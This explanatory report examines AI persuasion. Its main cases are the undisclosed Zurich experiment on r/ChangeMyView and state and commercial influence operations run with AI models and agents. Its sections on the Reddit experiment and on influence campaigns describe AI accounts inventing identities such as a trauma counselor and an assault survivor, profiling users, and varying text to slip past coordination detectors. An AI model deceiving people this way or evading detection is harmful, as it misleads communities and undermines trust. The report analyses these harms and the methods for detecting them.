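Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tested whether people post less misleading content after being corrected and did not detect a reduction. They followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction, comparing posts that had a public note with similar posts whose proposed notes X never showed. After a first correction, the number of posts people wrote changed by −0.1% (95% confidence interval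 −2.7% to +2.6%). The number of misleading posts, as judged by a GPT model over four days on either side of the correction, rose by 3.8%. This increase was not significant (−0.7% to +8.4%), but the interval makes a useful reduction unlikely.

The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material wrote 10.2% more posts after being corrected. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3%, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. These users may have been defying the correction, but X didn't choose at random which posts received a public note, so something else may have made them more active at the time.

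The study counted only original posts, so it would miss changes in what people repost. In Mosleh and colleagues' earlier Twitter experiment, it was corrected users' reposts that got worse. The corrections in the study also ended in June 2024, more than a year before AI writers arrived. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI note annoys its target less than a note from a political opponent, or whether it is easier to dismiss.

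## What happened in the undisclosed Reddit experiment?

From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, without labeling them as AI-written. The project, which began at the University of Zurich, was undisclosed automation, in which readers take machine-written messages for a person's own. On X, by contrast, raters can see which proposed notes come from AI writers. The team reported that its AI was three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human members. The AI probably won more awards per comment than people did, but the comparison was too uneven to show how much more persuasive it was.

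### The forum and the replies

On r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Every direct reply has to question at least part of the opinion. If a comment makes the original poster reconsider, the poster can award it a "delta" (∆).

The team described its method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft paper written while the experiment was still running. The software handled new posts in six steps:

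1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with web search, filtered out posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. The software randomly assigned each remaining post to a generic, personalized or community-styled reply.
3. For personalized replies only, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. Models wrote 16 drafts. Generic and personalized drafts came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Community-styled drafts came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.
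5. Another model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes, so that the reply didn't appear instantly.

None of the users knew about the experiment. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely claimed in their instructions for guessing people's traits that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model could disregard ethics and privacy.

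The team said that a researcher had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. But the team's plan, which Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed the review to happen "before or shortly after" a comment appeared, and a review after posting can't protect someone who has already read the comment. Reviewers were to delete comments that were ethically problematic. They were also to delete any that mentioned being written by AI, which protected the experiment rather than the readers.

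### Invented people

The reviewers let through many false life stories. One account posed as a male survivor of sexual assault, another as a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* also describes fake doctors, lawyers and veterans, and a supposed former surrogate mother who argued against banning paid surrogacy.

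Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, examined 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. They used a language model to label the comments and checked samples of the labels. In 42.9% of the comments, the AI claimed a social or professional identity or a personal experience to support its argument. In 46.1%, it referred to the identity of the other person or of a group.

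The Decoder suggests that the false identities were part of the personalized condition. If the three conditions were about equal in size, some must also have appeared in the other conditions, because 42.9% is more than a third. A model given no information about the poster could still invent a biography for itself.

Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the AI cited outside sources in about three-quarters of its comments and disagreed with something in 93% of them. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counterarguments made no appeal to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI with people in the same threads, so differences in topic may explain some of the contrast.

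### Was the AI really three to six times as persuasive?

The claim rests on these figures from the draft paper:

| | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 |
| Community-styled | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 |
| People | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 |

The human rate covers direct replies across the whole forum. The team counted generously for people in one respect, crediting a human reply with a delta if the poster awarded one anywhere in the discussion that followed. But the experiment randomly assigned posts only among the three kinds of AI reply, not between AI and human replies, so other differences between the AI and human replies could explain part of the gap.

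One difference is that the team left out deleted posts, which removed 583 of the 1,061 posts the AI had answered when the team wrote the draft. Munger argues that this could explain the entire effect if posts where the AI failed were more likely to be deleted. It could probably explain much of the effect, but not all of it. If the remaining 478 posts were split evenly among the conditions, the AI earned about 70 deltas on them. Even if it earned none on the deleted posts, its success rate over all 1,061 would be 6.6%, which is 2.4 times the human rate.

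The final totals support the same conclusion. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%, just under three times the human rate. Both estimates count every failure against the AI, but they still use the same human baseline, which has other problems.

One of those problems is unequal effort. The AI posted the best of 16 drafts, and its released comments had a median length of 226 words, while the human average includes people who quickly wrote one sentence. Munger also points out that the team did not control for truth. A person who has never been a trauma counselor can't honestly use a counselor's experience to win an argument, but the AI freely claimed such experience. Because the team did not randomly assign the false identities, the experiment can't show how many deltas resulted from them.

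The team also made a fairer comparison, with experienced members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year and had earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The personalized AI had a higher success rate than 98% of them, and the community-styled AI had a higher rate than 75%. These members presumably knew how to argue on the forum, but their success rates still include their short comments, and most of them probably didn't make up a new personal history for each discussion.

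Profiling people was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and it brought little or no benefit. The personalized replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Earlier survey experiments also found that information about a person adds little.

A delta is a public statement by the poster, not a measurement of their beliefs before and after. In an example from the draft paper, someone argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, and a commenter replied that unequal pay would cause resentment among teachers. The poster awarded a delta and thanked the commenter for raising factors the poster had "previously ignored", but did not necessarily abandon the proposal. Nobody checked weeks later whether posters still held their new views. Posters had also asked for counterarguments, so a neighbor who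 complains about the pool or the hostel may be harder to persuade.

In *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, Alpert and Adams (2025) add that the team did not control for other bots. Some of the posters who awarded deltas may also have been bots.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether AI can out-argue people. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, the AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. After coaching, the experts were as persuasive as an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This supports Munger's point about effort, because much of the AI's advantage seems to come from producing more information faster.

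### How it came out

The team used 34 accounts. Reddit itself shadowbanned 21 of them, which hid their comments without telling the accounts' owners, and the other 13 got past its filters. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the team disclosed them.

The draft paper says that users never raised concerns about AI during the experiment, and that this hints AI botnets could blend into online communities. But at least one person, Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator of the forum, recognized one of the accounts as a bot and didn't report it, according to an interview in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*. He suspected a foreign government was behind it.

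On March 17, 2025, after the experiment ended, the team told the moderators about it. MacGregor recalls that the researchers answered questions quickly and shared the account names and ethics documents. The moderators complained to the university and asked for an apology and for the results to stay unpublished. They feared that a journal article would turn the forum into a "sandbox for researchers".

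The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. But it called the risks minimal and the findings important, and said suppressing publication would be disproportionate, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. On April 26, the moderators told the forum's members what had happened.

Reddit then banned the remaining accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Within days, the researchers apologized, promised not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

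The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully, but this advice wasn't binding. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterward.

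The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. When Swissinfo published its report, the university was still investigating, and the canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation.

Although the paper was withheld, its findings survive in a draft that Retraction Watch saved, and Jaidka and Ahmed's 2026 study used the released comments. But the promise not to publish meant that other researchers could not check a full paper, including its treatment of the deleted posts.

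### Could the experiment be justified?

The researchers argued that people come to r/ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. According to Notebookcheck, they called the lack of field experiments an "unacceptable gap". In their draft, they warned that malicious actors could use the same methods to sway public opinion or interfere in elections, and urged platforms to prepare.

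The moderators objected to the lack of consent, the impersonation and the profiling. They also said that the committee had reviewed a plan for values-based arguments, and that the team had switched to personalized ones without another review. The researchers replied that they had used only broad traits and a two-step process to protect privacy.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that research without consent can be acceptable under certain conditions. The risk must be low, the knowledge gained must justify the research, and there must be no other way to answer the question. Researchers must also tell participants afterward and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that research in a community, like research in a school, needs permission from whoever is responsible for that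 community, which on Reddit means the moderators.

The university considered the danger to individuals minimal. MacGregor says the researchers reasoned that comments like theirs appear online all the time. That is reasonable for a comment about teachers' pay, but Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably took the experiment out of the low-risk category, while admitting that an ethics committee might not have predicted it. An abuse survivor could have taken advice from a counselor who didn't exist. The team counted deltas and didn't measure distress, so its results can't show whether this happened.

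Consent from the original poster would not have covered everyone at risk, because other people on r/ChangeMyView also read the fake testimony and some may have repeated it. In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) compare such research to medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, in which researchers must also keep the infection from spreading to people outside the trial.

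The experiment may also have harmed the forum itself. A forum for changing minds depends more than most on people trusting that they are talking to other people, and Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether they would still have that trust.

The team's defense that disclosure would have ruined the study applies to hiding that AI wrote the comments, but not to falsely claiming to have survived rape. Testing whether an AI can argue well doesn't require inventing an assault. The researchers could have forbidden claims about personal experience and deleted any that still appeared, which would also have made the comparison with honest humans fairer.

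Munger proposes a simpler test, under which a field experiment is ethical if its intervention is good in itself. This test would allow Munger's own 2016 Twitter experiment, even though its accounts had invented identities. It would presumably allow the human-looking accounts in Bär and colleagues' counterspeech experiment. But the Zurich team thought its comments were harmless too. If researchers alone decide what counts as good, the test offers little protection, so someone outside the team should apply it.

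The experiment's question has social value because platforms can't prepare for hidden AI persuasion in real communities if nobody has studied whether it works. But an experiment has to answer its question well to justify the risks to its participants. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the project's scientific quality was dubious and that "bad science is bad ethics". The uneven baseline and the false identities make its main result hard to interpret.

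The experiment may also make better research harder. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research argues that companies use ethics scandals to justify restricting outside researchers while continuing to experiment on their own users.

### Other ways to find out

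OpenAI also used r/ChangeMyView to test how persuasive its models were, but it worked from a downloaded copy and recruited testers to judge the arguments, so no unsuspecting forum member received a reply from AI. However, a tester who finds an argument about teachers' pay convincing may have had no opinion to change. Such tests are good for comparing models or drafts, but they measure readers' ratings rather than changes in belief.

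Researchers can run experiments on real users with moderators' permission. The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. Foote and colleagues also had moderators' permission to run their Reddit chatbot, but most of the communities they approached didn't agree, and those that did may not be typical.

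Researchers could have asked the moderators of r/ChangeMyView to announce that some replies during a set period might come from AI. They could have let members opt out, banned false identities and identified the AI's comments at the end. They could then have randomly assigned each post to an AI or a volunteer, with similar limits on length and time. This would have given a much better estimate of the AI's advantage than a comparison with the forum-wide average.

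Researchers can also run experiments on open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own apps, feeds and moderation services without the company's cooperation. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain how to do this on a live network in *Open Platform Field Experiments*. For example, volunteers could install an app that randomly adds an AI-written reply below some posts. Only the volunteers would see these replies, which reduces the risk to bystanders.

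The researchers would control only part of what volunteers saw, and people who install a research app may differ from other users. The researchers would also still need consent on an open platform. A hidden bot that replies to strangers on Bluesky would raise the same objections as one on Reddit.

### Does asking for consent spoil the result?

People who know they are in an experiment may become suspicious or try harder to be reasonable. Misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene write in an article quoted by Swissinfo that some research would be impossible if participants knew they might see misleading information. The Zurich team could fairly say that paid survey participants differ from people defending an opinion in public.

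People can agree to take part in a study without knowing exactly what it is testing. Murphy and Greene give the example of describing a misinformation study as research on news in general and explaining its real purpose afterward. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants gave consent before a person or an AI tried to persuade them, and learned at the end which it had been.

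Researchers can get participants' consent even for a study that spreads false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and everyone who talked to an AI promoting a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving.

In an experiment closer to everyday life, Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 participants to different versions of a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another behaved normally until a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question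 about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Kalla's result supports part of the realism objection, since the more natural setting produced very different findings from a conversation arranged to persuade. It also shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion over weeks without planting fake people in a public forum, but a private chatbot can't reproduce a debate in front of an audience. Expecting people to say no is a poor reason not to ask them, so if a forum's moderators refuse to allow such a test, researchers may have to accept a less realistic one.

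## What changes when automated persuasion is scaled up in secret?

The Zurich team ran 34 hidden accounts on one forum, while some political operators now run hundreds or thousands. An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, and AI could make such campaigns more harmful in at least five ways. It makes text cheaper to produce, and it can word every message differently so that filters looking for duplicates miss them. It can also tailor replies to individuals, make a minority view look like the majority's, and lead people to suspect that genuine users are bots. There is good evidence that operators produce more text with AI, but much less evidence that the text changes what people think.

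### Documented campaigns

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer described fox8, a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts. They reported that the accounts used stolen images, replied to one another, and promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. They didn't name an operator, and they studied how to detect the accounts rather than whether anyone believed them.

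By September 2026, the New York Times had reported that state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms had run thousands of fake accounts with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant instructions. US officials told the newspaper that agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify.

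One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents posted comments both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of the Israeli elections. The firm's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that they had little success and that the project was defensive research, not an influence campaign. Sellek has an obvious reason to play down the effect. Still, the firm could easily have generated comments for all 10,000 accounts, so the shortage of working accounts limited how much it could post.

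AI companies can sometimes see a campaign before it starts, because its operators use the companies' models to prepare it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. The company rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads but not how many people it persuades. The scale runs from Category One (content that stays in one community on one platform) to Category Six.

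| Who ran it | What they used Claude for | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | Four |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | Software to target Malaysian voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
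| People working for Russian state media | News articles, captions and voiceover scripts | No single rating; some text went on air |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, fake personas, posts in several languages | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 300 invented news stories | Three |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist, profiling people in Iran | Two |
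| One person in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for a UN session, files on politicians and journalists | Three |

The Bangladeshi operation needed little human attention once it was running. One script prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and another scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. In most of the other cases, people decided what to say and Claude did the editing, programming or office work.

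Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. Operators reached the most people when they could use state media or an existing radio station. This suggests that getting an audience is harder than producing text, but Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience. Anthropic also chose notable cases for the table, so it isn't evidence of how a typical campaign performs.

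In October 2026, OpenAI reported on a Russian operation that had set up a fake research center in Latin America (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). OpenAI rated it Category Five, the highest for any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to create fake leaked documents, but that much of what the center published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The OpenAI report also covers an Iranian network that invented seven Western journalists and produced nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times'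 *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

A Russian campaign that OpenAI disclosed in August relied more on social media posts and was less successful. It promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community. Most posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels reportedly had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each (Security Affairs, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category Three.

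### How strong is the evidence for each harm?

The evidence is strongest that AI makes persuasive text **cheaper to produce**. One person in Bangladesh and one advertising agency in France each produced what would once have needed a newsroom. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger, but they call the output "AI slop". However, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russia-linked propaganda site that had started using AI, and other researchers cite their study as evidence that AI can increase output without reducing credibility.

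**Varied text** makes old filters less useful. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) explains that operators of earlier bot farms repeated themselves, which helped researchers and platforms find them. LKM's system could rewrite one news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Even so, Anthropic noticed signs of coordination when LKM's supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

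**Replies tailored to individuals** are also in use. The MEK-linked operators had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of this. According to Lawfare, leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that builds psychological profiles and generates personas. There is less evidence that such tailoring persuades people. It made messages little more persuasive in the survey experiments described earlier, but none of them tested a message that seemed to come from a friend. The deception can also do harm without persuading anyone. The MEK-linked operators grouped people inside Iran by details such as city, occupation and arrest history, which would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it.

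**A false majority** could mislead people even if no single message convinces them. Suppose 20 residents comment on the refugee hostel, 12 in favor and 8 against. If someone adds comments from 30 fake residents who oppose it, opposition appears to rise from 40% to 76%. A reader who trusts the neighbors' judgment may then change sides, and a councilor may change a vote. The Kenyan operator asked for tweets that looked like spontaneous public comment, and the Malaysian operation's records include a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. These cases show that operators try to fake popularity, but Anthropic's reach ratings don't measure whether readers misjudged what most people thought.

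The evidence for a **loss of trust in genuine users** is mostly indirect. In Møller and colleagues' discussion experiment, people who had AI tools were much more likely to suspect others of using AI. A resident who suspects that many of the accounts on the town's page are fake may ignore a real neighbor, or accuse one of being a bot. Removing fake accounts protects users, but exposing a campaign can add to the suspicion. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) mentions that X recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts, and users who see that number learn how many fake accounts they may have been reading.

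### The warning about AI swarms

The most prominent warning comes from 22 researchers in *Science* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*). They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

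An ordinary botnet might post "No hostel here!" 500 times. In a swarm, one invented resident might worry about the school and another about parking, while a third agrees with both. If the neighbors ignored the parking complaint and argued about the school, the agents would talk more about the school. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms could test millions of small variations and spread the successful ones faster than any human team. Swarms could also stay in a community for years, slowly changing how its members talk.

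The researchers worry most about false agreement. The combined judgment of many independent people is often better than one expert's, because their different mistakes partly cancel out. A thousand accounts run by one operator share the same bias, so readers who count them as a thousand opinions will be far too confident in what they appear to agree on. Swarms of such accounts could also harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life.

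Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and growing skepticism toward unverified content might limit them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that the components of such swarms already exist, but that nobody has shown fully autonomous swarms to be widely used. The campaigns in the New York Times investigation come closest, because agents reportedly ran every stage. The MEK-linked operation had shared software with long-term memory, but a human committee approved material. Most of the other operations in Anthropic's report were run by people with help from AI.

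### Is attention harder to get than text?

Skeptics reply that the main obstacle has always been reaching an audience, not writing. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo argued in 2024 that AI helps operators produce and translate more, but that they still have to get the material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter is the usual example. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove some of the limits on such human-run campaigns, which is possible, but adding accounts doesn't guarantee more readers.

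DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion. This is a fair reading of the company reports, which count articles, accounts and sometimes views but don't measure changes in belief.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's persuasive power in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. The absence of visible cases counts against the most alarming predictions. But a secret campaign has no control group, and an ordinary poll's margin of error would hide a shift of half a percentage point, which could still decide a close election. The best direct test so far is probably Kalla's eight-week chatbot experiment, which found very little effect from hidden persuasion.

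The cost of persuasion also depends on attention. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments in which Chen, Kalla and colleagues compared chatbots with conventional campaigning. In the first, they randomly assigned 5,150 people to watch an unrelated video, watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy, or discuss the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot posed as a person in some conversations and identified itself as AI in others. The teacher's video and the chatbots were about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. The second experiment covered college tuition for illegal immigrants, transgender people's use of restrooms, and the minimum wage. Again the chatbots had no consistent advantage, and the human messages may have done slightly better.

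The researchers then used simulations to estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. But they concluded that traditional methods still scale better, because it is hard to get many people to talk to a political chatbot.

An invented example shows how the cheaper method can lose. The basic calculation is:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to take part ÷ share of participants persuaded

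If it costs $3 to bring someone into a conversation with a chatbot and 5% of those people change their minds, each persuaded voter costs $60. But if only 100,000 people in the country are willing to talk, the campaign can persuade only 5,000 voters, for $300,000, before it runs out of people. A campaign with $1 million could persuade 10,000 voters by traditional means, at $100 each. If 10 cents of the $3 pays for the AI, making the AI free would cut the chatbot campaign's cost per persuaded voter only from $60 to $58.

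These estimates come from an older model and may be out of date. They also apply to conversations people choose to have. A covert account can comment under a post people are already reading, so nobody has to sign up, but a comment usually gets far less attention than a conversation.

Operators may also reach people indirectly, through AI tools that repeat their claims. In October 2026, a Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda publishes mainly to feed such tools. It copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit but that AI developers' software may collect as training data. If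 this works, a campaign could reach people who never see its accounts or websites.

Some operators don't need to persuade anyone. The Russian campaign Storm-1516 spread invented stories about Ukraine's president, which researchers at Clemson University tracked through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix report that Russian operations now rarely aim to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about. A town that spends a month arguing about an invented crime at the hostel has less time to discuss its budget, even if most residents never believe the story.

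### Detecting messages and detecting campaigns

A single-message detector estimates whether a model wrote a particular text. This is difficult with short posts, and a correct answer may not help much, since an honest person might have used AI to fix their grammar. The best text detectors available in 2023 couldn't tell the fox8 bots from human accounts, but the bots were identified by their coordination.

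Detectors of coordinated activity look for similarities that would be unlikely among independent people, such as in when accounts post, whom they repost and which links they use. Most of LKM's fake commenters were created in the same two months, and its websites used the same hosting.

Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, combined detecting individual AI-written messages with looking for clusters across many messages. Grimme mixed messages written by a GPT model into real social media data. Of the single-message detectors tested, one based on the language model RoBERTa did best. Grimme then added up that detector's results by user, period and topic. This recovered clear patterns in the artificial campaigns. In real data from the 2024 US presidential election, it indicated growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity.

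Weak evidence from individual posts can become strong when combined across an account. Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If each account has 20 posts and the detector makes its errors independently, about 1 in 3,000 human accounts will get six or more flags, compared with 99.8% of accounts that post only AI-written text.

The weak point is the assumption that the detector's errors are independent, because someone who writes stiffly or in a second language may set it off repeatedly. Even if the errors were independent, checking a million human accounts would produce about 330 false accusations. An operator can also limit each account to a few posts, which leaves less evidence to combine for each one.

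Grimme's result from the artificial campaigns therefore deserves more confidence than the one from the election. In the artificial campaigns, Grimme knew which messages were fake. Nobody knows this for the election, so some of the apparent growth could be due to the detector's mistakes or to ordinary people using AI more. A detector that recognizes text from one GPT model may also miss text from newer ones. And coordination isn't proof of deception. Software could flag the coordinated replies of a group like #jagärhär as suspicious even though its members are real people using their own accounts.

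AI companies have another source of evidence because they can see what customers ask their models to do. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI. But no company can see the prompts when operators run a downloaded model on their own computers, as operators could in the campaigns the New York Times described. Platforms then have to rely on what the accounts do in public.

### Do well-meant campaigns share these harms?

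Fake accounts can create a false majority and damage trust even when their messages are true and their cause is good. Suppose a refugee charity created 40 fake residents to support the hostel, and all of them posted accurate facts. The council would still get a false idea of how many residents wanted it. If people found out, opponents could dismiss genuine supporters as bots.

Other harms depend on how the charity uses AI. It could write many replies with little effort and post them from one account under its own name, without pretending that they came from many people. It would still invade residents' privacy if it searched their old posts to tailor those replies. Even openly labeled replies could crowd out the neighbors if there were too many. X's AI note writers work at a much larger scale than any charity, but they work openly and their notes need approval from human raters.

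Schroeder and colleagues doubt that helpful swarms could cancel out harmful ones. Outrage and fear often spread better than careful arguments, and honest groups can't use deception or impersonation and remain honest. They would consider defensive AI only under independent oversight, with clear labels and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. They think it is especially risky for governments to use, since governments could use it to suppress dissent.

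In *Pentagon Document*, Biddle (2025) reports on a document showing that the US military wanted AI technology for overseas propaganda campaigns, including to "suppress dissenting arguments". The people who wrote the document presumably thought they were serving a good cause, as many operators do, but that wouldn't help a reader abroad who mistook government messages for the views of other citizens.

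Schroeder and colleagues recommend sending defensive messages only after someone has verified the manipulation, and favoring precision over volume. If a fake account claims that the hostel will cost each household $400, the town can post one labeled correction with a link to the budget. A hundred AI-written versions would add no evidence, and residents would have to scroll past them to find what their neighbors think.

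## Does disclosure change the effect, and who must disclose?

Telling readers that AI wrote a message usually makes it only slightly less persuasive, if at all, although they may think less of the sender. The better reasons to disclose are honesty and trust. In the EU and the United States, however, someone who checks an AI-drafted reply and takes responsibility for it usually has no legal duty to label it.

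### The same message under different labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an argument written by GPT-4o for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing.

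Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Messages with the AI label persuaded people 1.0 point less than messages with the human label, which was not a significant difference (−2.9 to 0.8). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief can't explain these results.

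Older participants reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one, although the results held regardless of age according to the paper's abstract. Few people have firm views on the study's topics, and the label called the AI an expert, so a plain "AI-written" label on a stranger's reply about a refugee hostel might have a different effect.

Experiments on conspiracy theories disagree about whether disclosure changes the effect. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. Telling participants that they were talking to an AI or to an "expert" made no significant difference to the effect. But only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described it as a person afterward, and 21% suspected it was an AI.

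Ballot and colleagues tested this with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when they called the chatbot an AI and by 13.8 points when they passed it off as a person, such as a journalist. But the second figure excludes 87 people, roughly a third of the group given the human label, who doubted they were talking to a human. If those 87 had changed their minds no more than the control group, the human label's effect would be about 9.3 points, much closer to the AI label's. The label may still matter more for health, where people have more at stake, and the correction about the town pool is partly a health message.

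The evidence is less favorable to disclosure when the outcome is trust in the sender. A reader can accept that the hostel will cost $3 per household and still trust the charity less for having AI write the correction. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people placed less trust in individuals and organizations that disclosed using AI. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), the experiments had more than 3,000 participants, and trust fell because people saw the use of AI as less legitimate.

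### Disclosing the purpose

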